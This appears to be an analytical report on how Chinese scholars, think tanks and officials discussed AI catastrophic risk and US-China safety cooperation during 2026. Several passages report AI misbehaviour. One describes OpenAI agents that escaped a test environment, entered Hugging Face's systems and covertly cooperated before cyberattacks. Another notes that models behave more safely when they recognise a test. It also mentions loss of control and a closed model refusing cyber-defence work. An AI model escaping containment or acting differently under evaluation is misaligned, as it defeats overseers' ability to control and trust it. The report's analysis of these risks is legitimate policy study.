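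Her most distinctive worry is that one government will mistake a failure for an attack. If an AI system in one country malfunctioned and caused damage in the other, officials there couldn't tell whether anyone intended it. They already distrust their rival, and AI systems act so fast that officials would have little time to investigate before responding. An ordinary malfunction at a bad time could cause such a crisis, even without superintelligence.

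Xiao thinks a sweeping agreement may be unrealistic and proposes smaller steps. Experts would compare methods of testing AI for safety and agree on terminology. The two sides would rehearse AI emergencies, together or in parallel, and find a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear. Her model is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up hotlines despite their rivalry.

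Such a channel would help with her main worry, since a government could explain an accident before the other side retaliated. It would do less about the hazards in her second essay, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026). There she singles out cyberattacks and biological misuse, and fears that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Comparing test methods might help experts notice that a model gives people such abilities, but Xiao does not say what should then be done about the model.

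Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao suggests building on this principle by bringing in Britain, France and Russia, taking it to the UN, and perhaps extending it to other strategic weapons. He also suggests that experts break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps and identify the risks that AI adds at each one. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so the US and Chinese governments would have to agree on red lines for its use.

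Qi Haotian gives a reason to go beyond the Lima principle in CISS's June collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. Qi argues that who decides to use nuclear weapons is only part of the problem, because armed forces embed AI at many points in the systems that inform and advise commanders. A leader could make the final decision but base it on faulty analysis. Better surveillance could also make the weaker side fear losing its nuclear forces and tempt it to use them first. Sun's step-by-step assessment would address part of this. But each side would have to reveal something about how its command system works, and Sun expects little transparency about nuclear weapons in the near future.

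People who have negotiated with China also see nuclear risk as a practical place to begin. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials to rate twelve topics for government talks. They gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The sample was tiny and came from Kimmel's own contacts.

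Sun also lists dangers outside the military that China and the United States share, including terrorist misuse, biological risks, deepfakes and "loss of control over advanced AI systems." His 2024 article with a CISS colleague mentioned uncontrollable weapons only among American worries. Sun now presents loss of control as China's problem too, but the change is modest. He gives it no more space than chatbots' factual errors, and *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities* concentrates on AI and nuclear weapons.

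Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is most worried about "small, malign actors," a phrase she borrows from Thomas Friedman. Such actors could use AI agents, automated hacking tools and deepfakes to do damage that once required a state. She also fears that autonomous weapons and automated military decisions could lead to miscalculation and loss of control. In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), Cai argues that the harder each country tries to make itself secure by getting ahead, the less secure both may become.

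Cai wants cooperation to be reciprocal, bounded and open. The two countries would exchange methods for classifying risks, testing models and reporting incidents, rather than one writing the standards and inspecting the other. Cooperation would be limited to high-risk matters, such as cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, autonomous systems that escape control, and AI in nuclear command. It would be open to the UN and developing countries.

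CICIR, the think tank under the Ministry of State Security, published its proposal on 13 May, the day Trump arrived. A research group from its Institute of American Studies wrote *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), which is mostly about how the two powers can coexist. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, the group cites Mythos as evidence that AI is advancing rapidly, and warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, information, financial and social security problems. The group believes that only China and the United States can lead the world toward an effective system of governance.

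CICIR's report is closer to an official position than the other three. Shi points out in *How China and the US can coexist peacefully* that the report proposed "constructive strategic stability" as the basis for relations the day before Xi used the same phrase with Trump. The think tank had probably heard in advance what Xi would say.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zenel Garcia (2026), who teaches at the US Army War College, advises caution about the report's friendly tone. He notes that "strategic stalemate," the report's term for the present phase of relations, is Mao Zedong's term for the middle phase of a long war, when the weaker side builds up its strength. The Chinese text also speaks of "seeking cooperation through struggle," which the English version softens. Garcia still thinks China's wish for stability is probably genuine. His evidence for caution comes from the passages on rivalry,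 not the one on AI, and a government that expects a long contest can still fear an accident.

| Source | Hazard | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian | Cyberattacks, biological misuse, accidents that look like attacks | Systemic risks that could become crises affecting everyone | Exchanges on testing, emergency exercises, a channel for incidents |
| Sun Chenghao | AI in nuclear command; also loss of control, terrorism and biological risks | Threat to nuclear stability; other risks not ranked | Wider agreement on human control, red lines, shared ways to assess risk |
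| Cai Cuihong | Attacks by small groups, military miscalculation, autonomous systems that escape control | Destructive power once limited to states | Reciprocal exchanges on high-risk uses, with a role for the UN and developing countries |
| CICIR | Loss of control over AI | Security problems in five fields, including nuclear and biological | Global governance led by China and the United States |

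The four agree more on the need for talks than on the danger. "Loss of control" also has different meanings. Sun uses it for people losing control of advanced AI systems. Cai mostly uses it for weapons and other autonomous systems, and for competition that slides into crisis. CICIR's five fields are so broad that they could include a model that escapes human control, a financial crash or both.

In these essays, Xiao, Sun and Cai use milder wording than the statements Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed with foreign scientists. They don't mention human extinction or ask any developer to stop or slow down. They were writing for diplomats, who were unlikely to agree to halt AI development but might agree to a hotline.

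The Chinese texts from these weeks are also not fully independent of one another. A sentence in CGAIG's preview of the summit, on telling a malfunction from a deliberate attack, nearly matches one in Xiao's essay. The center's later analysis echoes Cai, its deputy director, on risks that appear only after wide deployment. Counting each text separately would exaggerate how many people reached these conclusions on their own.

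### Xiao Qian in September 2025 and May 2026

Xiao had written about the same rivalry eight months earlier, in a September 2025 essay on American AI policy. Her closest reference to catastrophic risk there was a remark that Washington was putting progress before precautionary oversight. She named no hazard and proposed nothing. Risk was the main subject of both May 2026 essays. In them she named cyberattacks, biological misuse and misread accidents, called the dangers systemic, and proposed practical steps. If these were her only writings, Xiao would appear to have become much more worried, and Mythos would be an obvious explanation.

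Xiao's other writings are evidence against this. In April 2025 she wrote of "the existential risks of AI." On 2 March 2026, before Anthropic disclosed Mythos, she wrote in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that China and the United States must not become joint contributors to "systemic, or even existential, risk." That language is stronger than what she used in May, after Mythos became news. Judged by vocabulary alone, her concern would have fallen, risen and fallen again in 13 months, which is hard to believe of someone who works on the subject full time.

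The September and May essays also had different subjects. In September Xiao was explaining a new American policy and the people behind it, while in May she was advising two governments on what to discuss. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026), from early May, supports this explanation. It opens with a report in which a US House committee accused China of buying and stealing its way to frontier AI. Xiao published the essay about ten days before her summit essays, so she was writing about rivalry and shared danger in the same two weeks.

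The change of subject can't fully explain the difference. In her September essay on the Action Plan, Xiao described the American race without calling it dangerous, though she had an obvious opportunity to do so. By May 2026 she was blaming the race for making accidents more likely and harder to interpret. *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (2026), a summary of her remarks at the Shanghai Forum, makes the same argument. Her concern about severe risk therefore seems to have held since April 2025, while her account of its causes became more specific. The American plan contributed to that account, since the race she criticizes is the one Washington declared.

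Her center published *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* for Chinese readers as well as foreigners. The essay opens the June collection, which also came out in Chinese.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University seems to have moved the other way. In spring 2025 Lu said that AI's existential risk was "more critical" than its risks to national or military security. Lu's essay in the June 2026 collection compares how China and the United States are pursuing AGI, without mentioning existential risk. The dangers Lu describes there are social disruption and technology becoming locked into one path. Lu associates instability more with the American approach, in which a few companies concentrate on ever stronger models, and considers the Chinese approach easier to control.

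Lu was writing about institutions, so the difference in subject may again explain the omission. But Lu's omission is more puzzling than Xiao's, because an essay about building AGI could easily have covered the danger Lu had called the most critical. Lu may have become less worried, or may have thought the point didn't suit an essay comparing two national strategies, but one essay isn't enough to tell which.

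### What Mythos changed

Xiao, Sun and Cai do not mention Mythos in their summit essays. Xiao's description of AI that speeds up the discovery of software flaws fits the model, but she cites the International AI Safety Report for that point. CICIR did cite Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was advancing.

Three weeks later, another CICIR author drew a very different lesson. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li Yan (2026) accepts that such models could break into financial, energy, telecommunications and defense systems, but Li's concern is who has access to them. Anthropic had shared Mythos with the American and British governments and with partners such as Amazon, Apple and Google, which Li calls an exclusive club that shuts out most of the world. Li concludes that China urgently needs technology of its own and has a chance to show the strengths of its system of governance.

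Li treats Anthropic's caution as an attempt to keep a monopoly. On this reading, the more dangerous a model is, the more China needs one like it, because its rivals already have it. Li is reasoning as if in a race, while blaming the West for zero-sum thinking. The grave threat in the essay is China's exclusion from a powerful technology, so Li expresses less concern about catastrophe than CICIR did in its report of 13 May.

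In the autumn of 2025, a Li Yan who headed CICIR's technology and cybersecurity institute warned of runaway AI. The Li Yan who wrote the June essay runs the CICIR president's office. They may be two people whose names are spelled the same in English, so the two texts can't be used to trace one person's views.

Geopolitechs says Mythos played a larger role in Washington. If the United States delays its most dangerous models for safety checks, Chinese companies will catch up unless they delay theirs too. If it keeps such models away from criminals but China does not, criminals can get equivalent tools from China. Both arguments give Washington a selfish reason to want Chinese safeguards. They assume that China will soon have models as capable as Mythos. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that this would take six to twelve months.

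The same author reports that Chinese policymakers and people in industry still mean something different by AI safety than the Americans do. They mostly discuss chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright, while the Americans want to talk about models that deceive people or escape control. Some Chinese experts ask why the United States keeps presenting itself as the leader on safety without a basic federal AI law, and think it should regulate its own companies first.

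This account is hard to reconcile with Xiao's. She writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading, and that unofficial talks have covered loss of control as well as cyber and biological risks. Both authors have seen such talks firsthand, but they may be describing different people. Xiao's center and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019. People who keep attending are likely to take each other's worries seriously, and their views are a poor guide to what an official at a Chinese ministry thinks.

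### How Fudan's analysts read American motives

The Fudan center's preview of the summit divides American opinion into three schools. Hawks believe China uses talks on AI safety to delay American restrictions while it catches up. Moderates want limited cooperation against terrorists and criminals, which they think requires no strategic trust. A third group sees the present calm as a pause in which each country builds its strength.

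After the summit, three of the center's research assistants wrote *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), which emphasizes Bessent's explanation that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead." They take this as a signal that the United States was not negotiating out of weakness. They also claim that Washington had, for the first time, publicly accepted China as a peer. That reading is generous, since Bessent also said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us."

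The research assistants doubt that America's lead is as large as Bessent implied. They cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in March 2026. They acknowledge that private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States. Geopolitechs adds that the gap is wider on expert-level tasks, and that the US government's testing center, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind. Chinese models were advanced enough to pose serious risks, but they trailed by enough that Chinese analysts suspected American safety rules would keep China behind.

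CGAIG's analysts see a diplomatic purpose in Bessent's focus on nonstate actors. Both governments can agree to keep powerful models from terrorists without limiting how their own armed forces and spies use them. That focus makes agreement easier but leaves out much of what the Tsinghua scholars proposed. Sun's nuclear red lines would bind states, and Xiao's scenario of a misread accident is a problem between states. It would also leave out the autonomous weapons on the Wall Street Journal's list.

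Bessent also said that the United States would put its best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world." The Fudan authors took this as an attempt to set the global rules. Cai published her demand for reciprocity on 14 May, during the summit, so she was probably not responding to Bessent, but their positions are directly opposed.

The research assistants see chips as the easiest way to check whether either side is sincere. Reuters had reported that the US Commerce Department would let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. None had arrived when the research assistants wrote. US rules gave the government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. The authors mention Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and say that accepting these terms could look like accepting American authority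 over supply chains.

Chip sales are easy to verify, but they are a poor test of whether a government takes catastrophic risk seriously. An official might restrict chips out of fear of what advanced models could do, or see no danger and sell them for the money. Beijing's hesitation over the purchase is equally weak evidence of its views on safety. Xiao, by contrast, wants to separate risk management from the competition over capabilities. That may be difficult in practice, because Bessent is a finance minister and the Fudan preview cites a Reuters report that the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating the AI agenda.

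### Open models and equal standing

Cai warns that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating ordinary technology and exchange as threats, such as civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of skilled people. Almost any of these can have a military or criminal use, so a government that wants to block a competitor can nearly always find a safety reason. China has experienced this with chips. Cai fears that without firm limits, a safety agreement would add barriers to trade and leave less room for cooperation on real dangers.

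Cai's warning is reasonable, but it conflicts with her account of the danger. She most fears small groups armed with AI, and a powerful open-weight model is one of the easiest ways for them to get it. Anthropic could restrict Mythos because customers had to go through the company, but no company controls access to an open model after its release. Cai credits China with a fast-growing open-source ecosystem, so a rule against releasing dangerous models would probably hurt Chinese companies considerably. She doesn't say how dangerous an open model would have to be before restricting it became legitimate.

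Fu Ying had defended open models in February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. Cai's warning is broader than Fu's defense, but both are defending the same national strength. So DeepSeek's success seems to have influenced the remedies Chinese scholars will accept more than the hazards they fear.

Cai also rules out intrusive audits of a model's weights, training data or core engineering, and refuses to treat one country's test results as an international standard. Geopolitechs describes similar worries among Chinese experts, some of whom suspect that joint tests could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. The alternative is to test models only from the outside, which is least reliable for the risk of deception, because researchers at Cai's university found in 2025 that models sometimes behave more safely when they recognize a test. Each government would then have to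 rely on the other's assurances, which neither is inclined to trust.

These conditions raise the question of whether Chinese concern about AI risk depends on the United States treating China as an equal. Some reactions around the summit were about status and had little to do with fear of AI. *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, a survey of Chinese reactions, reports a feeling that Washington was at last acknowledging China as an equal. The monthly review *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026) cites Huang Ping, who saw the AI talks as a brief opportunity for China to secure a place in global governance.

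But the scholars' concern predates that feeling. Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi warned of catastrophe in 2023 and 2024, when American companies had a clear lead. Cai's conditions apply to what China would sign, and the dangers she describes would be just as great if Washington rejected all of those conditions. In a Chinese journal article, *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), she counts shared risks among the forces that restrain conflict between great powers, and also urges China to strengthen its own technology.

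Equal standing mattered much more to the remedies. Sun's and Cai's measures need American participation, and Cai's need it on equal terms. The two countries could run Xiao's exercises in parallel, but her other steps also require both governments. If the talks failed, little in these essays would make a dangerous Chinese model safer. This is partly because the summit was about what the two countries could do together. But none of the three scholars mentioned Zhou Hui's proposal from the previous year for a legal power to suspend high-risk AI work, which China could adopt without American consent.

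## Escaped agents, open models and Xi's speech, summer 2026

On 4 July 2026, seven weeks after Trump left Beijing, Zeng Yi told the World Peace Forum, a security conference in Beijing, that there has always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction. This warning was far starker than anything Xiao, Sun or Cai had written for the summit, and the news site Guancha (2026) used it as a headline. Zeng now holds a chair at Renmin University and runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. About three weeks before he spoke, a Party journal had published an essay that treated the fear of replacement as a misunderstanding.

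### Is AI a tool, or should it be one?

Zeng argued that people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He also said they will never build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, because every system will have gaps. He concluded that people can use AI as a tool but must make their own decisions. Agents particularly worry him because they act on a person's behalf. If humans lose control of their own behavior, starting with agents, he expects a "social disaster."

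This conclusion is broader than the argument supports. Nobody can prove that an autopilot or a medicine is safe in every case either, but people rely on both because a failure does limited damage and engineers or doctors can learn from it. Zeng's rule makes sense for a superintelligence, which might leave nobody able to correct its mistakes, but less sense for an agent that books train tickets. It would also rule out many of the agent uses that China's AI+ campaign encourages.

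Zeng also said loss of control would come when humans wanted to give up their responsibility. In this second sense, people could lose control to a system that never tried to escape. In January he had asked developers to slow down, and in July he also asked users not to surrender their judgment. He described the possible outcome as gravely as he had at the UN in 2023.

Yang Jianlei (2026), a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, took almost the opposite view in *在廓清认知迷雾中把握人工智能发展的时与势* ("Seizing the Moment for AI by Clearing Away the Fog"). The essay appeared in Red Flag Manuscripts, a sister journal of the Party's main theoretical magazine, Qiushi. Yang explains that a large model compresses huge amounts of data, extracts patterns and uses them to predict what comes next in new situations. This imitates intelligent behavior, but in Yang's view it gives the system no consciousness,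 values or moral responsibility of its own.

Yang then draws on Marx's historical materialism, in which a society's tools show how far its productive forces have developed. Yang sees AI as human labor and intellect stored in a machine, and so classes it as a new tool of production. It will free people from dull and dangerous work, but they will still be the ones who act and decide. Yang therefore describes both the panic about machines replacing humans and the opposite belief, that algorithms can solve everything, as a "fog," and warns that either could lead to strategic misjudgment. Yang fears instead that China will stay dependent on foreign chips and software and keep improving other countries' ideas rather than producing its own.

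"Replacement" can mean unemployment or extinction, and Yang's argument is mostly about work. A system without consciousness can still do great damage while pursuing a goal that its developers specified badly. Yang himself writes that machines are changing from tools that passively carry out orders into "active collaborative agents" that can perceive and decide, which is the change Zeng fears. Both men want AI to be a tool, but Yang thinks it is one by nature, while Zeng thinks people have to keep it one and may fail.

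Yang's essay addresses risk by calling for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, though by "control" it usually means Chinese control over chips and software. Yang also criticizes the "worship" of ever-larger models and prefers small, specialized ones, which would incidentally reduce the dangers at the frontier. Yang is a computer scientist, so the essay is not evidence that governance scholars had become less worried. It wasn't the journal's settled position either. In the same feature, Wang Xiaowei, whose view is closer to Zeng's than to Yang's, argued that people adopt AI before they have examined its risks, and that the more it takes over their judgment, the more urgently they must ask how to remain in charge.

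### Xi's speech and the safety forum

Xi Jinping opened WAIC on 17 July with his first keynote in the conference's nine years. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines." He said AI should be a trusted tool, which is closer to Zeng's use of the word than to Yang's. He also wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control."

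Xue Lan's expert committee had used nearly the same phrase in 2021, and Xi had repeated it in 2023. But according to Arcesati, in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the Chinese text of the speech contains Xi's first known reference to loss of control (失控) over AI in particular. He had raised the danger in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. The safety section of the official English version does not mention loss of control and refers to preventing "abuses and malicious use."

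Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks." Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, thinks this overlaps with the Western distinction between misalignment, in which systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and misuse by people. Her comments are in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society collection. Arcesati thinks the wording could indicate a fear that AI will behave unpredictably, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about misalignment as foreign safety researchers understand it.

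A week later, a commentary on Qiushi's website applied the same pair of terms to agents. It called for more safety within the agent itself and for measures against risks that arise from its use. This supports Loke's reading of the terms but doesn't settle how severe a danger Xi had in mind, because inherent flaws also include less severe ones, such as a flaw that makes an agent delete the wrong files.

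Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who contributed to the same forum as Arcesati, attributes the new emphasis to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged behind, she writes, decision makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant and minor problem. Now that the models are near the frontier, she argues, Beijing has to address shared international concerns if other countries are to accept its leadership. This is the clearest argument that China's technological success, which DeepSeek made visible, increased official attention to severe risk. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

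The order of events only partly fits Lu's account. In September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, TC260 had already described AI seizing control from humans. By the summer of 2026, Chinese officials had also seen Anthropic's Mythos and agreed to talks with Washington, and either could have made safety more prominent in Xi's speech. Lu is also explaining the behavior of leaders, whereas the scholars began issuing warnings while Chinese models were still behind.

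Two days after the speech, Xue joined the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, which Concordia AI held during the conference. Sina's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) ("Several Results on AI Safety Governance Released in Shanghai") reports that more than 20 experts took part and lists three themes: monitoring of frontier risks, loss of control over agents and emergency response to it, and global risk management. Concordia AI was already advertising the forum under that name on 17 July, so agents were probably on the program before the month's most serious incident became widely known.

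Xue spoke alongside Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yoshua Bengio, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists their topics as open weights, recursive self-improvement and global AI governance. Xue had been warning of catastrophe with foreign scientists since 2023, so his presence at the forum does not show that he had become more alarmed.

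Zhou treats safety as an engineering problem. Paul Triolo, who attended WAIC for the Asia Society, describes a presentation in which Zhou combined tests of a model's capabilities, safety, behavior as an agent and tool use in one process that continues throughout the model's life. Repeated testing matters for agents because one that is safe in conversation may become dangerous when connected to a company's computers. The process was a method for anticipating frontier risks, which Zhou had called for in March.

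The laboratory is well placed to carry it out because it trains large models itself, so it has access to their inner workings and experience of how they fail. But Triolo points out that it would be judging its competitors' models, and that there is little public evidence that it has the legal authority to demand access to them before release. In his view, the Shanghai laboratory builds the tools for testing, while Xue's institute and Zeng's in Beijing work out which risks are worth testing for.

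At the forum, Concordia AI launched the second version of its platform for monitoring frontier models. In May it had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what it considers a key threshold.

### Who is to blame for an escaped agent?

*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI left a test environment in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 24 July Qiushi's website published a commentary on the incident, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) ("Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"). The byline, Zhong Yan, looks like one of the pen names that Party outlets often use.

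Zhong accepts that loss of control is a real risk and explains why it does not require malice, using Nick Bostrom's example of an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. It keeps taking more material, land and energy until the whole planet serves that purpose. Zhong concludes that even if everything people say to an AI is safe, its actions may not be. An agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small, harmless steps into a course of action its designers never imagined. People therefore have to think carefully about an agent's goals, powers and limits.

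The paper clip example is a good answer to Yang's essay, which the same publisher had posted six weeks earlier. Yang relied on AI's lack of consciousness and values. The system in the example has neither, and it is dangerous because it lacks values.

Zhong cites foreigners for expert opinion. Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behavior onto machines. Zhong sides with those who take the risk seriously. The commentary cites no Chinese scientist or scholar, although Zeng had spoken in Beijing only 20 days earlier, so it is weak evidence that Chinese scholars had persuaded the Party's editors.

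Zhong blames American policy, arguing that Washington leaves AI development to the market and pays too little attention to safety, so its AI is very likely to go badly wrong. Zhong cites the July incident as proof. Zhong also argues that the European Union's strict rules hold back innovation, which makes China's approach look like the sensible middle course.

The incident does not prove as much as Zhong claims. By the commentary's own account, OpenAI's researchers had relaxed the models' safety limits to measure their capabilities, and the barrier around the test then failed. A stricter law might have required a better barrier, but Zhong names no Chinese rule that would have done so. In 2025, Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan praised Chinese regulation for exempting research, and a test like OpenAI's could fall under that exemption. The paper clip argument also applies to any capable system with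 a narrow goal and enough tools, whatever the policy of the country it comes from.

Blaming Washington may have made it easier to publish such a frank account of the danger, but it also lets readers accept that AI might escape human control and still assume that the problem is American. After DeepSeek, several foreign analysts expected China to worry more about an accident in a Chinese laboratory. Zhong asks the world's leading AI companies, which would include Chinese ones, to be prudent and install guardrails, but never discusses a Chinese failure.

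Zhong writes that the answer to risk is "certainly not" to refuse to develop and use AI, and that governance should speed up while development continues. Hardly anyone in the Chinese debate argues for such a refusal. Zeng wants developers to move more slowly toward superintelligence and keep their safeguards, but he is happy for people to use AI as a tool. Zhong doesn't say what should happen if governance can't keep up, the case in which Zeng's advice and the commentary's would differ most.

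A website commentary also carries less authority than an article in the magazine. In November, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Qiushi had warned of a threat to human survival.

### Models that nobody can recall

On 16 July, the day before Xi spoke, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of coding ability, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In his speech, Xi asked countries to encourage open source and, in the next paragraph, to keep AI under human control, two aims that can conflict for the most capable models.

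Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for abuse, repair every copy or switch the model off. If the Chinese government discovers a danger after release, it can order the company to take the file down, but it cannot order people abroad to delete the copies they have already downloaded. Any effective check has to come before release, when nobody yet knows what thousands of outside developers will do with the model.

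DeepSeek's success gave China more to lose from such checks. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* notes that the free release of DeepSeek, and later of Alibaba's Qwen models, led people around the world to use Chinese technology. American companies were keeping even their older models closed, so China gained goodwill as well as users. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes many kinds of organizations behind China's open models, so a limit on release would affect much more than one company. The state has also acquired part of DeepSeek, according to Alvin Wang Graylin, another of the Asia Society's visitors, so it would be restricting its own investment.

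Open models are also central to what China offers poorer countries. A government that cannot afford to train a frontier model can run a Chinese one on its own machines. On the eve of WAIC, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* adds that open models spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries and widen the market for Chinese chips. If Beijing later withheld its best models on safety grounds, critics could accuse it of placing one country's security above everyone else's, as Xi accused others of doing in the same speech.

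Most Chinese experts who have written about open release accept it as the norm but disagree about the exceptions. Fu Ying defended openness because it helps outsiders find faults, while lawyers such as Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui wanted light rules for most open models and more caution at the frontier. Cai Cuihong worried more about governments using safety as an excuse to block open models. Tsinghua CISS took up the question again after Kimi K3 appeared, asking how far open models are global public goods and what new risks they bring once they can act as agents.

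The July incident gave Fu's argument some support. Loke reports that defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, after an American company's closed model refused to help with cyber defense. A closed model's safeguards can fail to distinguish defenders from attackers. Defenders can adapt an open model to their needs, but so can attackers. Openness helps most where defenders can fix a weakness quickly once they know about it, as they often can with software. It helps much less with a pathogen, because a vaccine takes months.

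The government seems to be moving toward the lawyers' position. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), with stricter treatment for riskier models. Loke expects pre-release testing, disclosure, post-release monitoring and bans on clear misuse, but no general ban on open models. Tech Policy Press infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk. That inference is fair, but officials may have decided without good tests of what the models could do.

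Tiers would work only if those tests can find a dangerous ability in time. The tiers would also have to account for earlier releases. If criminals can already do something with last year's open model, withholding a new one prevents little. Regulators could therefore approve a series of small steps and end up allowing a model they would have refused at the start.

Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing their model weights. Graylin suggests that the laboratories had not been told of the plan, that officials disagreed, or that the planned restriction was narrow. Arcesati could not tell whether the idea came from fear of dangerous models or from a wish to protect Chinese know-how. In October, Concordia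 AI concluded that the new controls did not mean China would stop releasing open-weight models.

### What visitors heard in Shanghai

In private conversations, Graylin heard less concern about AI risk in China than the speeches and forums at WAIC suggested. He found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. They define AGI as software "smart enough to do human work," which hardly covers Zeng's fear that humans could be replaced as a species. People close to the regulators told Graylin that regulators understand safety as control of information and security, above all keeping AI from producing politically sensitive content. Weapons misuse got little attention.

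Graylin therefore expects American proposals about runaway AI to fail in Beijing, but thinks proposals about misuse by criminals and terrorists have a better chance. Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong had both given such misuse a prominent place before the May summit, which suggests that they understood what their audience would accept.

Triolo attended the same conference and thought afterward that Chinese ideas about safety had matured a great deal in a year. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me." Triolo was mainly describing research institutes, while Graylin was mainly describing companies and regulators, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Graylin also noticed that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Neither names most of the people he spoke to, and both met only a small part of a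 very large industry. Even so, Graylin's evidence is a reason not to judge Chinese AI developers by what Zeng or Xue says in public. Sixth Tone reported that more of the conference's forums covered applications and computing power than any other subjects.

Several of Graylin's contacts blamed American chip controls for the neglect of safety. They argued that testing a model for dangerous abilities takes computing power, and that a laboratory short of chips will test less thoroughly. If Washington really cared about safety, they said, it would let China have more chips. The claim about testing is plausible, especially for agents, which testers have to run through long tasks many times. But the contacts also had an interest in the conclusion, since Chinese participants asked for relief from American sanctions and export restrictions more often than for anything else.

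The argument also fits badly with Graylin's other findings. A laboratory that does only the safety work its regulator requires would probably spend extra chips on training a stronger model. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 despite the controls, and testing a finished model usually takes far less computing power than training it. More chips would allow better testing, but companies would need a reason to do it. Several people told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN.

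## Replies to American extinction warnings, September to December 2026

In July 2025 the White House declared that the United States had to win an AI race. By September 2026 some of the people developing AI were warning that it could kill everyone. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published "An Alien Mind," an essay in which he conceded that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. Two days later Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked previously, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent.

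Company leaders then began to talk about slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers "pace the frontier," and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government for rules to slow development. But Donald Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. The accord the White House signed with AI companies on 29 September contains only voluntary commitments. Washington still wanted to win the race, so Chinese writers now had to respond to both that aim and the company leaders' calls to slow down.

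### The foreign ministry and the press

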